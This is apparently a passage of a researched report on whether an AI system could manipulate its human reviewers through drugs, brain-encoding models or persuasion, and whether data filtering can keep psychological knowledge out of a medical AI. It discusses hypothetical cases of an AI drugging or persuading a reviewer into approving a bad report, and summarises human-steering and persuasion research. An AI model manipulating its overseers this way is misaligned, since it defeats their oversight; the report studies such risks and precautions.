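In a related study, participants filled in a questionnaire about private matters, put it in an envelope and chose whether to seal it before handing it over. The Belgian team that ran the study had reported that people on oxytocin were vastly more likely to leave the envelope open. Several members of the same team later tried twice to repeat the finding and failed both times (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015, *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*). Their samples were large enough to rule out a big effect but not a small one.

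Oxytocin may still affect trust in particular settings. *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in People with Borderline Personality Disorder* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier ones) in which oxytocin raised trust in members of a person's own group but not in outsiders. It also cites evidence that oxytocin can make people more suspicious when they know little about the other player. If so, the effect depends on whom the person already counts as a friend, and a stranger who gave someone oxytocin to gain their trust might make them more suspicious.

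An AI trained on the research literature of 2010 would have learned that oxytocin makes people more trusting, and any plan based on this would probably have failed. As with small brain-imaging studies, the published literature probably reports more ways to influence behavior than actually work.

### The search for a truth drug

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) spent over a decade looking for chemicals that would control people's behaviour. Its best-known programme for this, MKUltra, ran from 1953 to 1964. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977) records the agency's director describing 149 subprojects, with 185 outside researchers at 80 institutions. At least six tested drugs on people who did not know they were taking part. An appendix quotes the aim of the CIA's drug research as "control of the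 activities and mental capacities of individuals whether willing or not".

Staff destroyed most of the MKUltra files in 1973, so nobody can be certain what the CIA learned. The surviving evidence suggests it learned very little. A paper on interrogation in the hearing record concludes that no truth serum exists. Sedatives made people more talkative, but also confused and suggestible. In one study, army psychiatrists questioned 17 drugged soldiers who were facing charges. One described a child he did not have, and another threatened to kill a stepfather who had been dead for a year. Afterwards, nine of the men stood by their confessions and eight took them back. In a Yale experiment, nine volunteers invented cover stories for shameful episodes in their lives. Under the drug, the mentally healthy ones could keep to their stories, while the more neurotic ones were inclined to confess, sometimes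 to things they had never done.

The paper identifies one effect that an interrogator could exploit. People waking from the sedative tend to believe they revealed more than they did, so the interrogator can pretend they have already confessed and invite them to fill in the details. This clearly steers the prisoner, but it does so through a false belief. The drug only makes that belief easier to plant, and the interrogator has to know what the prisoner is afraid of having said.

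John Gittinger, a CIA psychologist, told the senators that he had reached much the same view of "brainwashing" by the early 1960s. Captors in China and Korea had changed what prisoners said through isolation, stress and long interrogations, without needing exotic drugs. The National Security Archive's *LSD, Assassination Plots, Domestic Spying Highlights of Sidney Gottlieb Depositions* (2025), which draws on testimony by the chemist who ran MKUltra, includes the assessment that the program's LSD tests and operations were "Probably Not a High Pay-off Program".

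The failure is only limited evidence of what drugs can do, because the research was dreadful. Senator Edward Kennedy pointed out that the people watching the secret tests were not qualified scientists and could seldom reach their subjects after the first few hours. Frank Olson, a civilian employee of the Army, fell to his death from a hotel window about a week after the CIA gave him LSD without telling him, and the secret tests continued for years. A careful programme might have found out more. Even so, the CIA had money, secrecy and very few scruples, and its own psychologist was more impressed by solitary confinement than by the drugs.

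### Putting people out of action

Governments have had more success with chemicals that merely stop people from acting. In October 2002, armed Chechen militants held more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces ended the siege with a chemical that acts on the central nervous system. It knocked out both the militants and the hostages, and many of the hostages died. The University of Bradford's *Global action needed to prevent weaponisation of toxin and bioregulator research* puts the deaths at over 120. A US State Department statement in LatestLY's *Nations Vote 85-10 for Ban on Developing Aerosol Nerve Agents* (2021) gives 129, or about one hostage in seven.

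The Russian forces wanted to disable the militants and spare the hostages, but the chemical affected both. It also could not do anything milder than knock people out, such as make a militant put down his gun. An anaesthetist can sedate people safely because she has one patient at a time, knows his weight and illnesses, and watches his breathing throughout, which nobody can do for a whole theatre. In 2003, Lynn Klotz, Martin Furmanski and Mark Wheelis calculated that even a chemical with a much wider safety margin than any known sedative could be expected to kill about a tenth of the people exposed this way.

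The same reasoning appears in international law. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as law enforcement. Some governments feared that others would develop weapons under this exception. In 2021, the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, decided that law enforcement does not cover the aerosolised use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system (*Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*). They cited their scientific advisers, who had warned that the safety margin is very low because the chemicals spread unevenly, people respond differently and the effect has to be fast. The members did not change the other permitted purposes, and they asked the advisers to keep monitoring the science.

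The vote was 85 to 10, according to the U.S. State Department's *Condition 10(C) Report*, which says that the American effort was partly a response to concerns about Iran and Russia. Russia voted against, and its envoy told the news agency TASS that the decision contradicted the Convention and did not say which chemicals it covered, although farming and medicine use about 10,000 such substances. He was right that there is no list, but the Convention has always regulated chemicals by purpose, so a hospital may keep a sedative that police may not turn into a weapon. A fixed list would be easier to apply, but chemists could get round it by making something new.

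The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, permanent harm or temporary incapacitation, all of which are changes in a person's state. A drug that left people healthy and alert but slightly more obedient would not fit this definition well. The drafters may not have considered such a drug, and so far the definition has not needed to cover one.

Michael Crowley and Malcolm Dando, who study arms control, think that this could change. Their *Lost in the Gap* (2023) argues that the treaties on chemical and biological weapons are not keeping up with science, and that toxins and bioregulators could fall into the gap between them. Bioregulators are the body's own signalling chemicals, which control things like sleep, mood and heartbeat. In November 2025 Crowley and Dando published a book on chemicals that act on the central nervous system, which Espona (2026)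 reviewed warmly. When it came out, Dando warned in the press that the knowledge doctors use to treat neurological disorders might one day be used to make people compliant, or even turn them into unwitting agents.

Their warning about incapacitating weapons is well supported. Soviet scientists worked on them, Russia used one, and the University of Bradford, where both men have worked, reports that the Chinese military has had one designed for use against individuals. Their warning about compliance is based on what neuroscience might make possible. Nothing in the published record, including the CIA's, shows a chemical that makes people carry out someone else's wishes. Even so, a weapon that kills one bystander in seven is reason enough to change the treaties.

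### What a model learns from tables of drugs

A domain-restricted AI that designs medicines would train on large tables of measurements. A typical row in a binding table names a compound and a protein, and gives the concentration at which the compound blocks half of the protein's activity. A metabolism table shows which liver enzymes break a compound down and how fast. A system could learn every row of both tables without encountering any information about human behavior. It might predict that a new molecule would activate a dopamine receptor, but it would have no way to infer that the drug could lead some patients to gamble compulsively.

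Side-effect data link drugs to what people do. Doctors, patients and drug companies report suspected side effects to regulators, who code them with MedDRA, a standard dictionary that has terms for rashes and liver failure but also for compulsive gambling and shopping. In 2014, Thomas Moore, Joseph Glenmullen and Donald Mattison searched 2.7 million reports of serious side effects in the US Food and Drug Administration's database and found 1,580 that mentioned an impulse control disorder. Such reports made up a share of all reports about dopamine agonists that was about 278 times their share of reports about other drugs. The ratio was highest for two agonists that bind most readily to D3, a type of dopamine receptor.

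So a system with both kinds of data could learn that molecules with a certain binding profile tend to make people gamble, and then predict the effect for a molecule that nobody had taken. This is real but rough knowledge about behaviour, and the system could get it from chemistry plus one column of codes. The database counts only reported cases, and reports become more common once newspapers and lawyers take an interest, so the ratio of 278 does not mean that agonists multiply the risk by 278. The rates in DOMINION differ by a factor of about 2.5.

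Engineers could delete the psychological codes, but that would make the system worse at its job. An AI used to find a better Parkinson's drug should have data showing that the existing ones ruin some patients' lives, or it may well propose another that does the same. Side effects also help researchers work out what a drug does inside the body. In 2008, Monica Campillos and colleagues looked for pairs of drugs that had similar side effects but were otherwise dissimilar, and guessed that each pair acted on a shared protein. They tested 20 of these guesses in the laboratory and confirmed 13. Deleting every symptom that involves thought or feeling would remove part of this evidence.

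A compromise would be to keep the codes and remove their meaning. The system's data would contain "event 4117" in place of "gambling disorder", and it would learn to avoid molecules that cause event 4117 without any indication that the event involves money. This would probably work for a model trained only on numbers. Rich enough data might still reveal some of the meaning, since MedDRA also has terms for divorce and financial trouble, and a system could learn that these tend to accompany event 4117. Removing the meaning would be useless for a system built on a general language model, which has already learned about gambling addiction and could link it to a drug from the drug's name alone.

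### Access, administration and feedback

Even with everything anyone has discovered about drugs and behaviour, a system that tried to drug its reviewer into approving a bad report would need access to her and a way to get the drug into her body. A program that writes reports has neither. The system would also need to observe the drug's effect on her, because people respond too differently for it to predict that effect. The CIA's testers had access to their subjects and could drug them, but rarely saw them again and so learned hardly anything.

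Some medical machines do have all of these. In closed-loop anaesthesia, a computer measures the electrical activity of a patient's brain and adjusts the flow of anaesthetic every few seconds to keep her at a chosen depth. It controls her state more steadily than many human anaesthetists can. This control would not help it get her to sign a document, because it can only make her more or less unconscious.

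Drugs can also take too long to change behavior. In 2005, neurologists at the Mayo Clinic described 11 Parkinson's patients who had become compulsive gamblers on dopamine agonists. In seven of them, the gambling started within three months of beginning the drug or raising the dose, and in the others it took a year or more. That would be too slow to influence a reviewer who has to decide by Friday. Carefully chosen words would be a far better way for an AI system to influence her, and would not require giving her a drug.

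Medicine itself provides one slower route. When an AI designs a drug and regulators approve it, doctors give it to patients, and reports of side effects come back. If the AI then trains on those reports, it has access, administration and feedback without having to deceive anyone. A drug that made millions of people slightly more impulsive could do a lot of damage before anybody noticed. US regulators approved two of the main dopamine agonists in 1997, but doctors didn't recognise how many patients were gambling until the middle of the next decade. This is a good reason for trials of AI-designed drugs to ask patients and their spouses about changes in behaviour. It would be an unreliable way to get a report approved, though, because the drug would affect the reviewer only if she were one of the patients.

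## Can brain data be used to design what people see and read?

An AI system that writes reports chooses what its reader reads, and reading changes her brain activity. Neuroscientists can raise or lower activity in particular neurons and brain regions by showing pictures or sentences selected with a computer model. It is much less clear that this changes behavior. Language models that use no brain scans already change people's opinions and persuade them to give money away.

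### Pictures for monkeys and sentences for people

A brain-encoding model predicts brain activity from what a person sees, hears or reads. It usually has two parts. The first is an ordinary AI model, trained on pictures or text, that turns a stimulus s into a long list of numbers, f(s). The second is a list of weights, w, that researchers fit to brain recordings:

predicted response = w · f(s) + b

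Here w · f(s) means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results, and b is a constant. Researchers present hundreds or thousands of stimuli, record the responses and choose the weights that best predict those responses. They usually add a penalty for large weights, which makes the model less likely to fit noise.

They can then use the model to choose new stimuli. They run it on many candidates, or alter one candidate step by step, until the predicted response is as high or low as they want. They then present the chosen stimuli to a subject, ideally a new one, and measure the real response. This last step is essential because a search through a million candidates finds stimuli the model is wrong about as well as stimuli that work.

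In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) designed images to control neurons in V4, a middle stage of the monkey visual system. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, they showed the monkeys and an image-recognition model the same pictures, then used the responses to match 5 to 40 neurons at a time to parts of the model. They used the model to create images that looked like no natural object. These images made the target neurons about 40% more active, on average, than natural images did. For most of the neurons they tested, they also managed the harder task of exciting one neuron while keeping its neighbours quiet.

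The model was nearly 90% accurate at predicting responses to natural images but only about 54% accurate for the synthetic images the search produced. The team measured only neural activity, so the experiment doesn't show that the images would have changed the monkeys' behaviour. Bashivan hoped that a good model of the neurons involved in emotion could one day help to treat depression, but this experiment studied V4, which processes shapes and colours.

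An image can strongly excite a neuron without people seeing in it what the neuron is thought to detect. Researchers have created images to excite face-selective neurons in monkeys by repeatedly selecting and recombining the most effective pictures. These images drew some of the neurons' highest firing rates. People found them somewhat more face-like than images made for other neurons, but did not see them as faces.

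Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) moved from pictures to words in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in an MRI scanner, and the team fitted an encoding model to the average response of the language network, a set of regions mostly on the left side of the brain. The model's input was a set of numbers describing each sentence, taken from GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. On held-out sentences, its predictions correlated at 0.38 with the real responses. Noise in the scans would have limited even a perfect model to about 0.56.

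The team then ran the model on about 1.8 million sentences and picked out 250 predicted to "drive" the network and 250 predicted to "suppress" it. Three new people read these sentences mixed in with the original 1,000. Compared with the original sentences, the network's response was 85.7% higher for the drive sentences and 97.5% lower for the suppress sentences. When four more people read the sentences grouped by type, the effect was weaker, with responses 12.9% higher and 56.6% lower. Very few people took part, but the model had not been trained on data from anyone in this second stage, so it had captured something people's brains have in common.

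One of the drive sentences was "Turin loves me not, nor will", and one of the suppress sentences was "We were sitting on the couch". Tuckute and colleagues concluded that the network responds strongly to surprising or oddly formed language. They did not test whether either kind of sentence changed what readers believed or did. A sentence like the one about Turin would not persuade a reviewer to approve a drug. Sentences that take little effort to read might be more useful to someone who wanted the reviewer to skim, but competent writers can produce those without a scanner.

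Newer encoding models cover much more of what people see and hear. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025), developed at Meta, combined pretrained models of text, sound and video and won a contest for predicting people's brain responses to films. The second version, described in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026), draws on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. It can predict the average response of a group that was not in its training data. On the cleanest dataset, the correlation between the predicted and actual group average was near 0.4, about twice the typical correlation between one member's scan and the rest of the group. The team could also adapt the model to a new person using up to an hour of that person's scans. Accuracy was still rising steadily as they added data.

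TRIBE v2 can also stand in for volunteers in some experiments. When the team gave it pictures of faces, it predicted activity in the region that responds to faces in real people. It also identified two regions that respond differently to sentences about emotional pain and those about physical pain. This result is about the closest the work comes to emotion, and it concerns where the brain processes such sentences, not how to make a reader feel anything. The team compared predictions with recordings and did not design stimuli to change anyone's brain activity or behaviour. D'Ascoli and colleagues write that the model treats the brain as a passive observer and does not yet represent how it produces behaviour.

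### Forecasting a market from a few brains

In neuroforecasting, researchers scan the brains of a few dozen people and use their average response to a song, advert or product to predict how well it will do with the public. They claim that the scans sometimes predict this better than the same people's opinions do.

In 2012 Gregory Berns and Sara Moore reported on a small group of adolescents who had listened to songs by little-known artists in a brain scanner. Activity in the ventral striatum, a reward region deep in the brain, correlated with the songs' sales over the next three years, but the adolescents' ratings did not. In the same year Emily Falk and colleagues scanned about 30 smokers while they watched adverts from three campaigns for a telephone helpline. Ranking the campaigns by activity in a region at the front of the brain gave the same order as ranking them by the increase in calls,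 while the smokers' own judgements gave a different order.

The best evidence comes from crowdfunding. In 2017 Alexander Genevsky and colleagues scanned 30 people who were deciding whether to fund real projects from a website. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, forecast which projects would raise enough money weeks later, but the participants' own choices did not. The team found the same pattern in a second study.

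One explanation is that a choice combines an early feeling of reward, which people largely share, with considerations that vary from person to person, such as what they can afford. The choices of 30 people would then reflect these personal considerations, so their reward responses would better predict what everyone else chooses. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest. A random guess would put three campaigns in the right order one time in six. Berns and Moore made their scans for another purpose and looked at the sales only years later. The studies were also small, so they may overestimate the effect, as many early brain-wide association studies did. Asking thousands of people for their opinions would also cost a company much less than scanning 30.

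Even if the claim is right, it concerns group prediction, the weakest of the four grades of behavioural handle. Someone could predict that a song will sell well without knowing who will buy it.

Scanning people is slow, so a company might prefer to predict their responses with an encoding model. Sahu and Pandey (2026) tested whether this works in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*. They used TRIBE to predict how strongly each second of the first minute of 48 YouTube videos would excite the brain's outer layer, then compared the predictions with YouTube's graph of which moments viewers replay most. People often replay openings regardless of their content, so Sahu and Pandey removed the effect of a moment's position in the video. The remaining correlation averaged 0.058, which was not distinguishable from zero, while loudness alone scored 0.040.

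They then trained a further model to predict replays from the whole pattern of predicted brain activity. The score rose to 0.47, but the increase was spurious, because a control that ignored the brain and assumed every video had the average replay curve also scored 0.47. With a stricter correction for position, the trained model's predictions matched other people's videos as well as the right one.

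The test has limitations. The analysis left out the nucleus accumbens, a region below the brain's outer layer whose activity forecast the crowdfunding results. All the videos were already popular, and with only 48 of them, the test could have missed a correlation of less than about 0.1. The study is also a preprint. Even so, the shortcut that would matter most to an AI system without a scanner failed a direct test.

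### Steering people without a brain scan

An AI system can run the same loop using behaviour instead of brain data. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first trained a neural network to predict people's next choice in a simple game from their earlier choices and rewards. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the first one by trial and error. Finally, they tested the adversary on people.

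In one game, players repeatedly chose between two coloured squares, hoping for a reward. The adversary assigned rewards to the squares to make people choose one of them, the target. It had to assign the same number of rewards to both, but it could waste the other square's rewards by assigning them when the player was unlikely to choose it. People chose the target about 70% of the time, so the adversary did steer their choices, though the decision was trivial. If a coin toss had decided which square was the target, each choice would carry about 0.12 bits of information about which one it was.

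The method also worked in two other tasks. In one, people had to press a key for most symbols but hold back for a rare one, and the adversary caused almost a quarter more mistakes by changing the order of the symbols. In the other, it played the trustee in the trust game that researchers have used to study oxytocin. It succeeded both when it aimed to make as much money as possible and when it aimed to split the money evenly. The adversary worked from records of what people did after various outcomes, without language, brain data or anything that resembled a theory of the mind. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, learned from a much larger collection of such records, though only to predict choices.

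There is also some evidence that images can influence people in this way. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that changes made to pictures to fool image-recognition models also shift how people classify them. The effect was far smaller in people than in machines, and designing the changes required no brain recordings.

Language is a much more powerful tool than coloured squares. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for bonuses. They moved opinions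 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The debaters then practised against the AI, saw how the team had instructed it and studied what it would have written in their place. They still lost, by 4.1 points. They matched the AI only when the team limited it to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about 90 seconds before sending each one. Without those limits, it wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very bad at spotting false claims.

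In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control group that had chatted about something unrelated, professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. So behaviour changed as well as opinion, though the sums were small.

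Five to ten months later, the AI's average influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and it had no detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months. This fading would do little to protect an audit, because a reviewer could still be misled on the day she signs. Her expertise would probably help more. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the subject (5.4 points compared with 7.0), though none of them was judging a technical report in their own field.

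The result for short, slow messages suggests that limiting how much and how quickly a system may write to its reviewers would be an easy but partial precaution. The limits reduced the AI's persuasiveness only to the level of well-coached champion debaters, who still moved opinions by almost 10 points.

### What a scan would add

An AI system that already understands language and behaviour would gain little from an encoding model when choosing its words. The model calculates its prediction from the text, so once the model is fixed, the prediction can't contain any information about the reader's decision that the text did not:

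I(decision; predicted response) ≤ I(decision; text)

Here I is mutual information. This follows from a general theorem, the data processing inequality. Brain data could still help during training by showing which features of a text people's brains respond to. This might be valuable if there were few records of how people act, but it would matter less for a system with millions of them.

Language models also seem to pick up much of this structure from text alone. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that larger models' internal states match brain activity more closely. In Sahu and Pandey's test, passing a video through the encoding model appeared to lose information. The features TRIBE extracted from the pictures contained a weak, uncertain signal of which moments people replay, but the brain activity it predicted from those features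 contained none. Sahu and Pandey suggest that a model trained to predict the typical response averages away the differences that matter for behaviour.

Recordings of the reader's own brain can contain information that is not in the text, such as whether her attention has wandered. Recordings as detailed as those in these experiments would require her to read the report while lying in a scanner. A system could learn something similar by asking her a question about what she has just read.

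Brain data would add more to a medical AI with no knowledge of language or behaviour, but its engineers could not use the current encoding models unchanged. TRIBE v2 depends on Llama for its text features, so engineers who excluded language from the system would have to exclude TRIBE v2 too. They would also have to check its training data, which contains about 120 hours of video and 71,000 sentences. The volunteers in these studies watched films and listened to podcasts, and some watched the sitcom *Friends*. If engineers included the whole dataset as neuroscience, the system might learn more about people from the episodes than from the brain scans.

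If the engineers allowed only scans and simple pictures, the system might learn to excite a chosen brain region, as in the monkey experiments. To learn which brain activity leads to which act, it would also need data that connect the two. Addiction researchers collect such data when they scan patients while showing them pictures of drugs or alcohol and ask how strong their craving is. A system trained on these data could probably learn to select pictures that increase craving, but it could probably also learn this from the pictures and answers alone, without the scans.

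Testing a stimulus on a person, the final step of the loop, is also much easier with behavioural data than with brain data. Tuckute and colleagues needed nine scanning sessions to test their sentences on three people. A medical AI that sends reports to hundreds of reviewers gets an approval or a rejection for each report. If its builders train it on those decisions, they are using the kind of data that Dezfouli and colleagues used to build their adversary.

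## Can training keep the bodily knowledge and leave out the psychological?

Experiments since 2025 show that developers can keep a language model fairly ignorant of a chosen subject, such as medicine or dangerous biology, by controlling what it learns in training. Psychology would probably be harder to keep out of a medical AI, because sentences about it are scattered through medical papers, and a strong enough system might infer some of it from the medicine that remains.

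### Rewriting papers as bare facts

MIRI suggests having a weak AI read medical papers and translate their findings into a special-purpose language, then training a medical AI only on the translations. Researchers at the US National Library of Medicine built a crude translator of this kind years ago. It is called SemRep, and it turns sentences from abstracts into three-part statements such as "aspirin TREATS headache".

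Papers are translated because they reveal much more than medicine. They mention the world outside the laboratory, and their detail reveals a lot about their authors. A methods section, for example, reflects the objections its authors expect, so an AI gets better at predicting the next word by learning how scientists think. It could learn much less about that from bare facts.

MIRI doesn't expect this kind of training to work indefinitely, because some medical problems require general intelligence, and a strong enough AI would infer what the wider world is like from medical facts alone. The builders would be trying to get useful medicine out of it before it began to think about game theory, programming, or the people who might switch it off.

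Translation would also cause problems that the note does not discuss. A medical AI needs to know how far to trust a finding, which depends partly on how researchers behave. The early studies of oxytocin and trust were small and exciting, and the main result did not hold up. A translator that reduced them to "oxytocin INCREASES trust" would have removed details that might have made a careful reader suspicious. It could attach the sample size to each statement, but journals' preference for exciting results is a fact about people, the kind of fact translation is meant to leave out. The AI would also be unable to take instructions in English, so somebody would have to write out every task in the special language and leave nothing to be guessed.

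The translator is an ordinary language model, so it might also pass on some of its knowledge of people without anyone noticing. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. But this happened only when both models started from the same base model, or nearly the same one, so builders could probably avoid it by training the medical AI from scratch.

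### Five sentences from a drug trial

The translator would need a rule for what to leave out. Suppose that the abstract of an invented trial, of a drug for an irregular heartbeat, contains these sentences:

1. The drug halved the sodium current in heart muscle cells.
2. Patients had palpitations on four days a month, down from nine.
3. Eleven patients stopped taking the tablets because they were afraid of having a stroke.
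4. Patients' pulses were 12 beats a minute faster when a doctor took them than when a nurse did.
5. These striking results could change how doctors treat the condition.

The table labels each sentence by discipline, by vocabulary, by Dennett's levels of description and by use. The last column, use, excludes any sentence that would help a system predict or influence people's choices.

| Sentence | By discipline | By vocabulary | By level | By use |
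|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sodium current | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 2. Palpitations | Keep | Drop | Keep | Keep |
| 3. Fear of a stroke | Unclear | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| 4. Doctor and nurse | Keep | Keep | Unclear | Drop |
| 5. Striking results | Keep | Unclear | Drop | Drop |

Only the sodium current gets the same label in every column. Sorting by discipline is not certain to remove anything, because the whole abstract is cardiology. Sorting by vocabulary removes the drug's main benefit, because palpitations are something a patient feels. But it keeps the sentence about doctors and nurses, from which a system could learn that a patient's pulse depends on who is in the room. The abstract's last sentence contains no information about hearts, but a system could learn a little from it about how to impress a reader.

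A translator can also do better than keeping or dropping a whole sentence by rewording it. It could record the third sentence as "11 patients stopped treatment", which keeps the number and leaves out the fear. This also loses some useful medical information, because a patient who stops out of fear is a different problem from one whom the drug has made ill. The pulse readings are harder to handle, because any translation that preserves the finding also preserves the hint.

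### The arithmetic of leakage

Suppose a medical training set contains 10 billion tokens, and 5% of them, or 500 million, are psychological. A filter that misses 1% of those would leave 5 million psychological tokens, about as much text as 40 ordinary books and roughly 0.05% of the filtered set.

The leftover psychology may be enough for a model to learn something from. When OpenAI built GPT-2 in 2019, it removed non-English web pages, but about 10 megabytes of French remained in 40 gigabytes of text, partly as quotations in English pages. GPT-2 still learned to translate French into English, though badly. The leftover psychology in the example would be about twice as large a share of the text. But a French phrase in an English article often has its translation beside it, which makes it unusually easy to learn from, and few of the leftover passages on psychology would be explained as clearly.

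A filter is most likely to miss psychological sentences that don't look psychological, such as the one about the pulse readings, so the psychological material left in the training data would not be a random sample.

### Removing medicine and keeping biology

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained language models to know biology but not medicine. Medicine was the forget domain, meaning the subject the researchers wanted to remove, and biology was the retain domain, the subject they wanted to keep. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and learned from educational web pages.

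Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens because medical content is spread so widely. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and about half of the text in the documents that a whole-document filter classed as medical was not medical. To label the tokens, they identified features in an existing model, Gemma 2, that respond to medical content. They used those features to label a sample of text, then trained a small classifier on it. In one version of the experiment, the new model received the medical tokens as input but was not trained to predict them. In the stricter version, they replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

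With the placeholder, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent figure was only about one 30th. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than the ordinary model in biology and no worse in other subjects. Their answers to patients' questions were mostly nonsense, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

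Even with a 7,000-fold slowdown, a filtered model could still learn medicine given enough computing power. If the figure stayed the same at larger sizes, a filtered model trained with 7,000 times as much computing power would know as much medicine as the ordinary 1.8-billion-parameter model. In these experiments the slowdown grew with the size of the model, so it might take much more. Nobody knows whether the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger, and Rathi and Radford suggest that it could reverse if very capable models learn from the few examples that slip through the filter.

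The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, well above the 1% in the leakage example. Adding even a few more errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it also removes more of the text the builders want to keep. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training.

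Rathi and Radford included human physiology and neurology in the medical knowledge they wanted the model to forget, but left out psychiatry, mental illness and psychology. So they removed much of the bodily knowledge and kept the psychological, which is nearly the reverse of what a medical AI would need. The experiment is some evidence that a classifier can separate the two. But they reported results for the retained subjects in broad groups, such as biology and subjects outside science, so we can't tell from the scores how well the model retained psychology.

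Removing psychological knowledge while keeping bodily knowledge would probably be harder than the reverse. Medicine has a specialized vocabulary, so a classifier can easily detect it from words like "catheter", but people discuss minds in ordinary words such as "want", "think" and "hope". A web page about gardening may contain no medicine, but it still reflects the fact that someone wrote it for readers.

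### Filtering in larger models

Larger models give similar results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens while trying to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the blocked documents for the final stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The team found no loss in unrelated abilities.

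O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as with the best methods for suppressing knowledge after training. But the models could use the missing information when it was in the prompt. Builders of a medical AI would therefore have to filter everything it reads in use as well as in training. A search tool could bring up a psychology textbook, and the system would learn something about a reviewer from the reviewer's comments.

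### The price in neighbouring subjects

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to cope with labelling errors by confining the unwanted knowledge to one part of the model. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens, and reserved a small part of the network for biology. Text labelled as biology could change only the reserved part. They used some of the other text to train the model with that part switched off, so that the model learned to work without it, and used the rest to train the whole network. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

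The table compares this method, called selective gradient masking, with two kinds of filtering. For each, it gives the share of computing power that an ordinary model could have saved while performing equally well.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Delete articles on neighbouring subjects too | 96% | 67% | −15% |
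| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures mean that the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general knowledge, because the researchers replaced what they removed with additional general text. Deleting only the biology articles led to a loss of just 7% in neighbouring subjects, which is encouraging. Masking removed more biology, but the loss in those subjects was 38%. However, these figures measure how well a model predicts the words of an encyclopedia, and a model could predict an article on heart drugs well without being any good at designing a heart drug.

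Masking still works surprisingly well when some of the text to be removed goes unlabelled. In a separate test, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, yet the finished model knew only about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. This is because the unlabelled Spanish mostly changes the part of the network that has already specialised in Spanish. At that rate, the 5 million missed tokens in the leakage example would have the effect of about 34,000. But Spanish is very easy to tell from English, and psychology may not separate nearly so cleanly from medicine.

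Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, moved knowledge within models that had already learned it. Their method, REX, works on "mixture-of-experts" models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The team added eight new experts to each mixture-of-experts layer, copied from the experts the router chose much more often for dangerous text than for ordinary text. Further training sent dangerous text to the new experts and taught the old ones to handle ordinary text without them. The team then deleted the new experts and applied RMU, an existing method that scrambles a model's internal response to a subject, to what remained.

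The method was tested on three models. For Qwen3.5, which has 35 billion parameters, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing scores 25%. On MMLU, a broad exam in dozens of subjects, it fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. The abstract reports a smaller MMLU loss, less than three points, because it compares the models with and without the new experts, after the earlier steps had already lowered accuracy by a couple of points.

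Most of the drop in score was in subjects close to the target. Biology and health subjects made up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57–75% of the drop. The clearest case was Intern-S2, another of the models, which scored 68.2% on those subjects after REX, compared with 85.8% for a version that had gone through only the RMU clean-up. The two versions scored within a point of each other on everything else. If the target were psychology, the closest subjects would presumably include psychiatry, neurology and the treatment of pain, which doctors would want to keep.

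### How quickly the knowledge comes back

Suppressing a subject after training mostly hides it. Jin and colleagues trained their models further on 250 million tokens of ordinary data with the life sciences removed. The score of Qwen3.5 treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% back to 78.3% on the weapons test. With REX, the score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%.

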